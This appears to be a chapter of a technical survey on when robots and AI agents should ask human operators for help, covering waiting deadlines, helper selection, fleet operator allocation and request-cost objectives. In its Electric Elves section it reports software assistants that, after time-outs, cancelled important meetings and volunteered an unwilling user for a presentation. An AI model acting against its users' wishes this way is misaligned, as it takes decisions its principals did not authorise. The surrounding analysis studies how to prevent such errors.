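| 1 minute | 18% | $0.94 |
| 5.3 minutes | 65% | $1.52 |
| 15 minutes | 95% | $1.02 |
| No deadline | 100% | $0.65 |

If answers took an hour on average, the best deadline would be only 27 seconds. The robot would gain almost nothing by asking.

This example has a best deadline only because the cost of delay accelerates. If delay cost a flat 50 cents a minute, waiting would bring an expected gain of 53 cents a minute however long the robot had already waited, so it should never give up. Scerri and colleagues show that never giving up is best whenever answers arrive at a constant rate and the cost of waiting doesn't accelerate, provided asking was worthwhile to begin with.

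A constant response rate is a poor assumption if the operator may have left the desk. Suppose delay costs 25 cents a minute and there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator is absent. The longer the robot waits without a reply, the more likely it is that the operator is absent. After about eleven and a half minutes, the chance that the operator is present has fallen from 90 to 47 per cent. The expected gain from waiting has then dropped to 25 cents a minute, which only matches the cost of delay, so the robot should act alone.

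### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed their model after a simpler method failed in their offices at the University of Southern California. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each user a software assistant named Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. The first version learned from users' past choices when to act on its own and when to ask. If it asked and nobody replied, it waited indefinitely, which kept the other people in the meeting room waiting.

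The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which the assistant acted alone. Performance improved, but some of the mistakes were serious:

- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from earlier examples.
- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
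- Tambe's assistant volunteered its unwilling user for a presentation after another time-out.

A five-minute limit on waiting for a reply could not suit every request. Users took five minutes on average to reply from their workstations and an hour when contacted on a handheld computer, while people deciding whether to give a presentation took about two days. If replies came at a constant rate, 63 per cent of those from workstations would arrive within five minutes, but only 8 per cent of those from handhelds would. When the limit ran out, the assistant also ignored how serious a wrong decision would be.

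The new version used a Markov decision process for each meeting, which tracked the user's location, the time until the meeting, earlier postponements and any reply. Its objective penalized making other people wait, moving the meeting, contacting the user and making a wrong decision. Postponing a meeting gave the user more time to answer, but the objective effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. It therefore favored one long delay over many short ones, and asking before cancelling anything important.

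For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers' simplified model gave an expected utility of 14.8 for acting alone, 41.9 for asking with a deadline and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting in which the user had a passive role and was away from the department, asking with a deadline scored 14.6, the same as acting alone. Waiting indefinitely scored so low because the researchers assumed that the penalty for waiting grew exponentially. The ranking of the options is more informative than the size of the gaps between them.

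The assistant asked most often when postponing a meeting would do moderate harm, because the right choice was least clear then. More serious mistakes therefore did not always make it ask more often. It could safely postpone without asking when the harm would be small, and safely decide not to when the harm would be great.

Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and their software assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the four mistakes happened again, although the assistants sometimes asked a few minutes earlier than necessary. These results from daily use are encouraging, but the researchers were among the users and did not run the old and new versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistant treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

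Some decisions didn't need a full planner. The assistants also held auctions to choose who would give the next presentation, and the costs and pattern of bids varied little between auctions. For this job, the researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then chose a presenter. In tests on records of three auctions, the two versions closed the bidding at similar times. A fixed deadline can therefore work well if response times and the cost of delay are stable.

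### Travelling to find a helper

Some robots need a person's help at a particular place. CoBot, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University, could find its way around a building but had no arms to press lift buttons. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes an early version that accompanied a visitor and asked for help when its estimated chance of success fell below a threshold. The visitor was normally close by, so the robot didn't have to look for anyone.

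A robot travelling alone that needs help with a lift has to choose between waiting there and fetching someone from an office. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, asked 50 people what it should do. In scenarios where someone might already be at the lift, participants said 60 per cent of the time that the robot should look there first. For help with making coffee, they said 80 per cent of the time that it should check the kitchen first. A person already using the lift or coffee machine can help with little extra effort.

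The robot chooses an office by estimating whether each occupant is in, willing to help and able to do the job. Willingness depends on whether the person is busy, how recently the robot last asked and how often it has asked that week. Leaving out the helper's walk and a few smaller costs, the calculation is:

cost of trying an office = travel + a × cost of interrupting + (1 − a × w × e) × cost of failing

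Here a is the chance that the person is in, w is the chance that they agree to help if they are in, and e is the chance that the help works. Suppose an interruption counts as 1 minute and a failure as 5. Two people each have a 90 per cent chance of being in, and both know how to use the lift, so e is 1. One is half a minute away but has helped recently and has only a 30 per cent chance of agreeing. The other is two minutes away and has an 80 per cent chance. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.73 × 5 = 5.05 minutes for the nearer person and 2 + 0.9 + 0.28 × 5 = 4.30 minutes for the farther one, so the robot should make the longer trip.

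Rosenthal and Veloso also needed a rule for when the robot should stop waiting at the lift and go to fetch a helper. When they modelled people as arriving at random at a constant average rate, the robot never left. They switched to a rule from the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how many trips lie ahead rents until the total rent equals the price of skis, then buys. If fetching a helper takes three minutes, the robot waits three minutes and then goes. Even if nobody comes to the lift, getting help takes six minutes, twice as long as going straight away. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how often people arrive.

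If someone uses the lift every five minutes on average, the robot will still be alone after three minutes about 55 per cent of the time. Under the ski-rental rule, it takes 3.9 minutes on average to get help, compared with 3 minutes if it always goes to an office and 5 if it always waits. But the rule interrupts office workers about 45 per cent less often than always going to an office. Rosenthal and Veloso's simulations showed similar reductions, with the robot visiting half as many offices on a floor where someone used the lift every five minutes and 20 per cent fewer where the interval was ten minutes.

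The trials with the real robot are harder to interpret. When CoBot only waited by the lift, it completed 66 trips between floors and found help after an average of one minute, partly because curious people were following it. In a later, preliminary trial, it waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving to find someone. Rosenthal and Veloso consider this better than the five to ten minutes they would expect if it only waited, but the 190 seconds do not include the time it then spent fetching a helper.

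### Who agrees to help

People who are present may still ignore a robot's request for help. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) studied this in an online game set in a virtual office. The 140 participants played an IT administrator who went from room to room repairing computers, usually against a time limit. A mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Participants helped correctly with 29 per cent of its 1,260 requests, declined 21 per cent and ignored 45 per cent. In the rest, they helped inaccurately or clicked by mistake.

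The researchers fitted a model with three inputs: how busy the person was, how often the robot had asked at recent encounters, and a hidden level of helpfulness for each person. For someone of average helpfulness, their published parameters give these chances of getting help:

| Time available | Robot asks at one encounter in five | Robot asks every time |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 49% | 49% |
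| Barely enough to help and finish the task | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough to finish the task | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests reduced willingness to help only when people were busy. Differences between people mattered even more. In the middle row, where the robot asks at one encounter in five, a person one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 78 per cent of the time, and a person one standard deviation less helpful than average would help only 3 per cent of the time.

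Nanavati and colleagues then built a planner that learned each person's helpfulness during the game. They tested it with 100 new participants against one planner that ignored individual differences and another that ignored busyness and recent requests. The robot earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 for each request:

| | Full model | No individual differences | No busyness or recent requests |
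|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Times helped | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Requests without help | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Points | 2.74 | 1.87 | 1.80 |

With the full model, the robot asked less often and received slightly more help. The percentages probably wouldn't apply in a control room, because the participants were playing bystanders with other work, while operators are paid to answer. But an operator who is helping another robot is also busy, so a planner could use the same method to predict slow answers instead of refusals.

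A robot that learns who is helpful may keep asking the same people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could unfairly burden women, whom people often expect to be more helpful, and suggest penalizing the robot for repeatedly asking the same person.

The robot also has to avoid giving up on someone too soon. In an example from *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot's estimate of the chance that a person would help fell to 5 per cent after two refusals in a row. After the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 per cent. Nanavati and colleagues made their planner learn more slowly because a refusal may have causes that the model leaves out.

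### Scheduling work around the people who support it

A planner can also consider who will be free before it gives a robot a job. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, extended their simulation of hospital deliveries to test this. One dispatch rule forecast how supporting the robots would delay the staff's other jobs, while another ignored this work. The score was the average lateness per request, with urgent specimens counting four times as much as other goods:

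| Dispatch rule | Weighted minutes late per request |
|---|---|
| Ignore the support robots need | 1.24 |
| Forecast that support | 1.08 |
| Forecast it, and send a robot only if staff are free | about 1.00 |
| Use porters only | 0.97 |

Part of the gain from forecasting came from sending fewer robots. To isolate the rest, Siwek and Świetlicka adjusted the rule that ignored support so that it sent about as many robots as the forecasting rule. The adjusted rule was still worse by 0.09 weighted minutes per request, because it assigned urgent deliveries to robots when the porters they needed were busy.

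Even the forecasting rule often called on staff when they were busy. It started 46 per cent of its robot trips when no porter was idle, compared with 18 per cent when the simulation sent about the same number of robots at random. The rule used a robot mainly when it forecast late deliveries, which tended to be when porters were busy. Sending a robot only if staff were free to load and receive it halved the number of calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly because the hospital used robots less.

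Staff availability also determined whether robots were worth using. When staff were always available, or unavailable 40 per cent of the time, the forecasting rule did about as well as porters alone. When staff were unavailable 80 per cent of the time, its lateness was 23 per cent worse than with porters alone. The point at which robots become worse than porters alone depends on the service times and staff availability that Siwek and Świetlicka assumed, so it would differ elsewhere.

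According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), Cai and colleagues (2022) scheduled robots that could finish tasks alone or faster with help, assuming that task durations were known. Costen and colleagues (2024) let robots bid for shared assistance, and their method also gave weight to learning how well each operator performed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* itself models software agents that may find the missing information while waiting for an answer, so a slow answer need not stop all progress.

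### If nobody answers

A good fallback action reduces the loss when an operator doesn't answer. In the example with the 5.3-minute deadline, the delivery robot has a 35 per cent chance of getting no answer. If no answer comes, it pushes on, with an expected result of $0.50, but waiting has already cost $1.40, so it loses $0.90 on average.

Suppose the robot could instead leave the meal in a nearby locker, for a value of $2.00, and would also do so whenever the operator said the gap was too narrow. The robot then has less reason to wait, so the best deadline falls to about three minutes. The expected result of asking rises from $1.52 to $2.38, even though the operator is no faster. If nobody answers, the robot still nets $1.54.

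Driverless vehicles usually fall back on a safe stop. Aurora's trucks can pull off the freeway if a request goes unanswered. Interiano describes this as part of a requirement that a missing answer, whatever the reason, should not affect the truck's safety. Waymo says in its letter to Senator Markey that its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. A car is also meant to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an operator confirms it. None of the seven companies specifies in its letter how long a vehicle waits for an answer before it falls back.

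Even a safe stop can delay the passenger or cargo, require someone to collect the vehicle and, as in the San Francisco power cut, block other traffic. Motional says that if its staff can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays stopped and the company may send someone to it. An accurate objective would therefore penalise a stop differently depending on whether it was in a traffic lane, on a hard shoulder or in a car park.

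Some backup measures also depend on the connection that may have failed. Tesla's operators can drive a stuck car slowly out of the way, but only after the system has checked the quality of the connection. A Waymo tool lets an operator prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour from a traffic lane on a fast road to the shoulder. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training. Both tools may save a recovery crew a trip, but neither can replace a manoeuvre that the vehicle can complete alone.

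A planner can account for gaps in radio coverage when it chooses a route. Suppose a short road has a stretch without a signal, where a robot has a 2 per cent chance of getting stuck in a way an operator could have fixed. If rescuing it costs $60, the gap adds 0.02 × $60 = $1.20 to the expected cost of that road. The robot should take a longer road with good reception if the extra distance costs less than $1.20.

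## Sharing one operator among several robots

When several robots share an operator, each request also delays the other robots that need the same person. Economists call this an external cost because it falls on someone other than the decision-maker. In the delivery example, a one-minute request brings the robot at the barrier a net gain of $2.15. If five more robots are waiting behind it for the operator, and delay also costs each of them 50 cents a minute, the request adds $2.50 to their costs and the fleet loses 35 cents overall.

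A request can also delay robots that join the queue later. Under the same assumptions as the earlier formula for one operator's queue, one more request adds this much waiting for other robots on average:

waiting added for others = utilisation / (1 − utilisation)² × average time to deal with one request

For one-minute requests, that gives:

| Operator's utilisation | Robot's own wait (minutes) | Waiting added for others (minutes) | Cost to others at 50 cents a minute |
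|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7 | 1.1 | $0.56 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 7.8 | $3.89 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | $45 |

At 70 per cent utilisation, the rule-of-thumb limit for an operator's workload, a request costs the other robots more in added waiting than the $3.15 that the answer is worth to the robot that asks. A robot that counted only its own delay and the operator's time would still ask, because its expected gain would be 98 cents. The figure for 90 per cent is too high for a small fleet, since the queue can't hold more robots than the fleet has. Pooling operators would shorten all of these waits.

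Papallas measured the effect on a small scale in a doctoral thesis about robot arms that reach into cluttered shelves. The operator guided 20 simulated robots one at a time and 20 in groups of four. Robots in groups were idle for an average of 15 seconds while waiting for guidance, and robots guided individually did not wait. The success rate was 60 per cent in groups and 70 per cent individually, a difference of two robots that may be due to chance.

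A person supervising software agents has to divide their attention in the same way. As Foster argues, one person can't review every decision of hundreds of agents, so supervising them means choosing which ones to look at.

### Search, work or ask

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, published in October 2026, Wang, Liu and Wang model several software agents that share one operator. Each agent's task is missing a piece of information. In one of their examples, an agent building a sales report needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another, working on an online checkout, needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The answers may be in existing records, or only the operator may know them.

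In each time period, an agent can either search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also send the operator a question, which takes none of its own time. The operator is available with probability a in each period and, when available, answers at most one question. While waiting for the answer, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds first.

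The model has a separate charge for each kind of cost:

- w for every period in which a task is unfinished
- c for every search
- κ for every question sent, which represents the interruption of notifying the operator
- η for every answer, which represents the operator's time

total cost = Σ (w × periods to finish + c × searches + κ × questions sent) + η × answers

If the agent withdraws a question in time, it incurs κ but not η. A model that combines the two into one penalty per request would not capture this difference.

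Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If p is the chance that they do, and α is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, then after k failures the chance that the next search succeeds is:

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance is 30 per cent for the first search, 21 per cent for the second and about 2 per cent for the sixth.

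Consider one agent that has run out of other work. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that its best policy consists of two limits on the number of failed searches. The first determines when it sends its question. The second determines when it stops searching while the question is open and the operator is away. With an open question, another search is worthwhile as long as:

q(k) × (η + w / a) > c

The term in brackets is the amount a successful search saves, which is the charge for an answer plus the cost of waiting for the operator. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, this is 1 + 1 / 0.5 = 3. After four failures, the expected saving from another search is 0.043 × 3 = 0.13, which is more than the search cost of 0.1. After five, it is 0.07, which is less than that cost, so the agent stops searching.

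The first limit depends on the charge for notifying the operator:

| Charge for sending a question | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If the charge for notifying the operator is low, the agent asks immediately and keeps searching while it waits. At a charge of 60, it searches six times before asking, one more than if a question were already open, because it avoids the charge if a search succeeds first.

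### Why a good agent may ask sooner

One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang, Liu and Wang show that the opposite can be true. Suppose one search settles whether the records hold the answer, the chance that they do is 50 per cent, the operator is available half the time, a search costs 0.1 and the other three charges are all 1. The expected total costs are then:

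| Agent's situation | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One period of other work, but no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

An agent with nothing else to do can search while it would otherwise be waiting, but one with a period of other work must postpone that work to search. If the busy agent instead asks the operator at once and the operator is available, it gets the answer while it works and finishes in a single period.

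In the last row's software, asking ends the search, so the agent can't look for the answer itself and withdraw the question. The agent should therefore search first, because asking early would mean giving up a low-cost search with an even chance of success. Allowing withdrawal makes it better to ask at once. This lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the operator has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent.

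The saving in this example is tiny. With these charges, an extra period of work changes the best first step only when p is between 0.42 and 0.525, and the option to withdraw changes it only when p is between 0.367 and 0.525. The underlying effects are more common. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the operator in at least 88 per cent of the settings that Wang, Liu and Wang examined. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in all of them, but raised the number of answers in 19 to 40 per cent. A manager who judged agents by how few questions they asked could therefore choose the design with the higher total cost.

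### A third task can reverse the order

With several agents, someone also has to decide whose question the operator answers first. The obvious method is to give each task a score based on its own urgency and its chance of finding the answer alone. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no such score always picks the best task in their model, and they give an example with three tasks:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the agent finds the answer itself |
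|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The operator is always available, no agent has other work, and one search settles whether the records hold the answer. A search costs 0.01, and sending a question and answering it cost 0.05 each. If every later decision is the best possible, the expected total costs are:

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
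|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the operator should start with A, the urgent one. B will probably still need an answer in the next period, but making it wait does little harm.

Task C can't be finished without the operator. If the operator starts with A, there is a 90 per cent chance that B and C will both still need answers, in which case C has to wait until the third period. If the operator starts with B while A searches, there is a 75 per cent chance that A will find its own answer and leave only C. Adding C therefore raises the total cost by 1.55 if A goes first, but by only 1.225 if B does. Adding C doesn't change A or B, so a score calculated from each task alone would rank them in the same order with or without C, and one of those two rankings would be wrong.

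### The pairwise price of shared attention

Calculating the best plan for the whole group soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations multiplies with every task. Wang, Liu and Wang approximate it by solving the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. They define the pairwise price of shared attention as the extra cost that two tasks incur because they share an operator:

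pairwise price = cost of the two tasks with one shared operator − cost of each task with its own operator

Suppose two agents have tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period. Neither agent can find its answer alone or do other work while it waits, and the operator is available half the time, so each answer takes two periods on average. If the operator answers the more urgent question first, the delays cost 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12 on average. If each agent had its own operator, they would cost 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 10, so sharing adds 2. In cases like this, sharing always adds the smaller delay cost divided by the operator's availability, here 1 / 0.5.

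To estimate the cost of a larger group, the method adds the cost of each task on its own to the extra cost each pair of tasks creates by sharing an operator. If a third task with a delay cost of 2 joins these two, the separate costs total 8 + 4 + 2 = 14. The three pairs add 4, 2 and 2, so the estimate is 22. This matches the cost of answering the questions in order of urgency, 2 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 22. The estimate isn't always exact when agents can still search or have other work to do.

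In each period, the Pairwise Coordination Policy chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated later cost. It handles the example with A, B and C correctly because at most two questions remain after the first answer, and the estimate is exact for two. Once no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum, but there is no such general guarantee while searching is still useful.

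### How well the pairwise policy works

Wang, Liu and Wang compared the policy with the true optimum on 864 invented portfolios, each a set of three or four tasks. They also tested a version that sets every pairwise price to zero, so that each agent weighs searching against asking but ignores the others, and three simple rules:

| Rule | Mean cost above the optimum | Worst case | Pairwise policy's mean saving |
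|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same policy with prices set to zero | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18 to 31 per cent come mostly from weighing whether to search, work or ask on each task. Pricing congestion saved only a further 1.1 per cent on average in these small groups, but in simulations of larger portfolios its saving rose from 2.3 per cent with four tasks to 12.1 per cent with 48.

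Most of that saving comes from extra searching. An agent that considers only itself won't run an expensive search that is unlikely to succeed, even though success would also free the operator for the other agents. In portfolios of four tasks with no other work and expensive searches, agents that ignored congestion searched 1.5 times in total, compared with 2.7 times under both the pairwise and optimal policies.

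The researchers then had language-model agents, running gpt-6.1-sol, choose suppliers for a purchase whose latest acceptable delivery time was missing. They ran ten portfolios of four tasks in each of four settings. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in three settings and tied for the lowest in the fourth, where the operator was always available and searching was expensive. Its clearest advantage over the version without prices was a saving of 11.2 per cent when searching was expensive and the operator was available only a quarter of the time. The underlying model predicted 9.4 per cent. The standard deviation across portfolios was 27.2 per cent, so ten portfolios are too few to establish the size of the saving.

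The model assumes that every answer is correct, as is everything an agent finds by searching. In the test with language models, a script played the operator and always gave the right answer. The results therefore don't cover mistakes like the remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The model also assumes that the operator's availability in one period doesn't depend on their availability in the period before, but people tend to answer several questions in one sitting.

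The policy also needs good estimates. When the researchers made it underestimate the operator's availability by 0.2, its average cost was 0.74 per cent above the optimum, compared with 0.53 per cent for the version without prices. An underestimate makes the policy set the price of the operator's attention too high.

### A priority score for each robot

A score for each robot can work well even if it isn't always optimal. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) calculates one for delivery robots that travel through a series of waypoints. At each step a robot may move on, stay where it is or develop a fault, and a robot with a fault can't continue until an operator helps. Operators can also take over a robot before anything goes wrong.

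Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless bandit. In a bandit problem, a player has to choose which slot machines to play. In the restless version, the machines nobody is playing keep changing too, just as unattended robots keep moving or break down.

The score is the Whittle index, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. To calculate it, the planner adds an imaginary charge for each step of an operator's help. The index is the lowest charge at which the robot would do just as well without help at that moment. Suppose two minutes of help would save one robot $4 and one minute would save another $3. The first robot's index is $2 a minute and the second's is $3, so the second gets help first. With several operators, the robots with the highest positive indices each get one.

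In tests with up to four robots and two operators, the cost under this rule stayed within 1.13 times the optimum. In tests with up to 25 robots, Dahiya and colleagues couldn't calculate the optimum, but the rule had a lower average cost than the other methods they tried. The worst of those methods sent operators only to robots that had already stopped.

The index is also fast to use. With nine robots and three operators, choosing which robots to help took about two millionths of a second, compared with 62 seconds for a method that looked two steps ahead. The planner calculates each robot's indices separately and in advance, so robots can join or leave without recalculation. But this also means the index can't account for a newcomer like task C. That probably matters less for these robots than for software agents, because a robot with a fault can't solve its own problem while it waits.

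The method requires indexability, meaning that raising the charge never makes help worthwhile where it wasn't before. Of 1,000 randomly generated problems, between 940 and 999 met this condition, depending on how heavily the model discounted later costs. A more serious limitation in practice is that the planner must know how likely each robot is to succeed at each waypoint, both alone and with an operator.

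### Bidding for an operator of unknown skill

A company seldom knows those chances for a new operator. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, let the robots learn them on the job. Before each step, every robot calculates a bid:

bid = expected result if the operator takes over − expected result if the robot continues alone

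The operator helps the robot with the highest positive bid. All the robots then update a shared estimate of the operator's skill based on whether the help worked. No robot pays for winning, so the bids only compare needs.

Learning creates an external benefit, because one robot's request can show all the others how good the operator is. A robot that considers only its own task will undervalue this. Costen and colleagues therefore add a bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty about the operator:

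adjusted reward = (1 − α) × ordinary reward + α × expected reduction in uncertainty

Here α is the weight of the bonus and is unrelated to the success of searches. In a test with two robots, one had mostly low-value tasks that would reveal a lot about the operator, and the other had a few valuable tasks for which that knowledge was useful. With α between 0.4 and 0.6, bidding did about as well as a planner that considered both robots together, and took 2 minutes per decision instead of the planner's 10.5. The robots learned too little about the operator when α was near 0 and gave up too much reward to learn when it was near 1.

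On a navigation problem with four simulated robots, bidding gave an average reward of −132, compared with −200 for the index method of Dahiya and colleagues. The index method assumes that the operator's success rates are known, but the test withheld them. The result therefore shows the benefit of learning about an unfamiliar operator more than any advantage of bids over indices. Each robot also had two minutes to calculate each bid, which would be far too long for a car waiting in traffic, although Costen and colleagues report that bidding still scored higher with less computing time.

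### Predicting which robot will get stuck

A robot that asks for help only when it is stuck has already wasted time. In *To ask for help or not to ask*, Papallas and Dogar (2022) tried to predict earlier when a robot would need help. They used a simulated warehouse where robots had to reach an object at the back of a crowded shelf. The operator chose an obstacle and showed where to push it. The robot then planned the movements itself, improving its plan over many rounds of calculation.

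According to Papallas' thesis, the system uses two neural networks to predict how good a robot's plan will be ten rounds later, one assuming that the operator helps and the other that nobody does. The difference between the two predictions is the predicted gain from help. Robots with a positive predicted gain enter a two-second bidding window, and the operator sees only the robot with the highest gain. In the previous version, robots requested help when their planning stopped making progress, and the first to do so got the operator.

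The new version asked for help in the 6th round on average, instead of the 25th, and with up to 20 robots it found plans significantly faster. With 30 robots the advantage disappeared, possibly because so many robots were waiting that help came late or not at all. The comparison shows where prediction stops helping, so it doesn't really establish Papallas's conclusion that one person can effectively guide up to 20 robots. The operator's own limit could be lower or higher.

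The predictions were also rough. In one bidding window, six robots had predicted gains between 4 and 67, but the network that predicted how robots would do with help had a typical error of about 157. The winner beat the runner-up by less than half a point. It was still a good choice, because the previous version had failed to solve that robot's problem at all. The system's success may therefore come more from asking for help early than from ranking the robots accurately.

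### Fleet-DAgger and return on human effort

Robots can also learn from an operator's help, so that they need less of it later. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to share operators among robots that learn this way. When an operator takes over one robot, the system records the operator's actions and uses them to train the control program that all the robots share. Helping a robot in an unfamiliar situation may therefore improve the whole fleet, while the benefit of helping one that is about to fail may be limited to saving its current task.

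Hoque and colleagues judged each method by its return on human effort, the fleet's total reward for each unit of operators' time. With M operators and N robots, it is:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total operator time)

The experiments used the number of completed tasks as the reward and measured operator time in hundreds of steps. Suppose 10 operators spend a total of 20,000 steps helping 100 robots, which complete 5,000 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 201 ≈ 2.5. If the same fleet got no help and completed only 100 tasks, its return would be 0.1 × 100 / 1 = 10. A company would be unlikely to prefer the second outcome, so the measure is useful only alongside the number of completed tasks.

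The best method in "Fleet-DAgger" sends operators first to robots that have stopped, then to robots that are unsure what to do, and then to those at risk of failing. For an initial period, it leaves stopped robots where they are so that operators can spend their time teaching. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 operators, its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of other methods. It also completed more tasks on all three problems. Two problems involved walking, and the third involved turning a cube in a robot hand.

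The simulated operators were computer programs that always acted the same way in the same situation. When two people supervised four real robot arms that pushed blocks, the method was only slightly ahead. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good moves. A robot that learns from them then appears unsure, even though any of those moves would work and it doesn't need help. The model also assumes that operators instantly understand each new robot's situation, which the studies of interruption and fan-out contradict.

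*Fleet-DAgger* introduced a method and a shared set of test problems, and later work still uses it as a reference point. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots, cites it as a way to direct operators to the robots most at risk, but notes that the method assumes identical robots and ignores network delays.

Some newer systems need less human supervision during training. *Genie Centurion* (2025) describes a learned component that replaces a person in judging whether a robot has completed each step. In *TILDE* (2026), a larger robot-control model replaces the human teacher and takes over when the robot goes wrong. Collecting training examples this way was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as with a person, but a robot learning to fold a dishcloth needed 60 attempts supervised by the model to do as well as one that had learned from 30 supervised by a person. *Learning from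 Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that needed expert supervision only at the start, then improved by using records of their own actions and of whether each task had succeeded.

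## Penalty, budget or guarantee: writing the cost into the objective

The delivery robot at the builders' barrier weighs an answer against a cost of $1.00 per request. That is only one way for a designer to limit requests:

| Form | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Charge per request or per minute | Maximises the value of the work minus the charge for all the help it uses |
| Charge for the first use | Maximises the value of the work minus the charge times the chance of needing any help |
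| Cap | Maximises the value of the work without exceeding a set number of requests |
| Guarantee | Uses as little help as possible while reaching a set success rate |

A penalty requires a figure for what help costs, a budget requires a figure for how much help is available, and a guarantee requires a success rate someone is willing to defend. Return on human effort is a poor objective by itself, as the earlier fleet example showed.

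Some requests should not be weighed against the operator's workload. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys software that offers help unprompted. Its model adds up weighted penalties for interruptions, questions, errors and lost privacy, but permission is a fixed rule. An agent that needs approval to delete a customer's records must therefore ask for it or leave the records alone, however busy the operator is.

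### The price behind a cap

Suppose a robot could ask for help on five occasions during a shift, and knows in advance that the answers are worth 4.0, 2.5, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With a cap of two requests, it asks on the first two occasions and gains 6.5. With a charge instead of a cap, it asks whenever the answer is worth more than the charge:

| Charge per request | Requests | Total value of the answers |
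|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 4 | 8.3 |
| 0.6 to 1.2 | 3 | 7.7 |
| 1.2 to 2.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 2.5 to 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 |

Any charge between 1.2 and 2.5 leads to the same choices as the cap of two. This range is the shadow price of a request, the gain that one more would bring. A third request would add 1.2, and losing the second would cost 2.5. If the robot could buy help in very small amounts, the two figures would meet at a single price. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a system that searches networks of linked facts within limits on time and computation, states the general rule:

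shadow price = increase in the best achievable result / increase in the cap

A manager who knows only how many requests the operators can handle can find the matching charge by trial. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a study of wireless networks with limited energy, starts each charge at zero and adjusts it after every training run. For requests, the same rule would be:

new charge = old charge + step × (requests made − cap), but never below zero

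With a step of 10 cents, a fleet that made 26 requests against a cap of 20 would raise the charge by 60 cents.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, tuned a charge to a budget for a small language model that did simulated household tasks. The helper was a better-trained model, not a person. The small model earned 1 point for finishing a task and paid the charge for each step on which it got help. Using records of earlier attempts, the researchers calculated how many requests each charge would produce, without having to retrain the model each time. On the harder tasks, the results were:

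| | Tasks completed | Predicted requests per task | Actual requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30% | – | 0 |
| High charge | 47.5% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Middle charge | 62.5% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Low charge | 60% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Help at every step | 67.5% | – | 7.8 |

About one request per task brought most of the benefit. The middle charge led the low one by only one task out of 40. The prediction error matters more for planning, because at the low charge the model made twice as many requests as expected. If the helpers had been human, a manager who relied on the prediction would have been badly short of staff.

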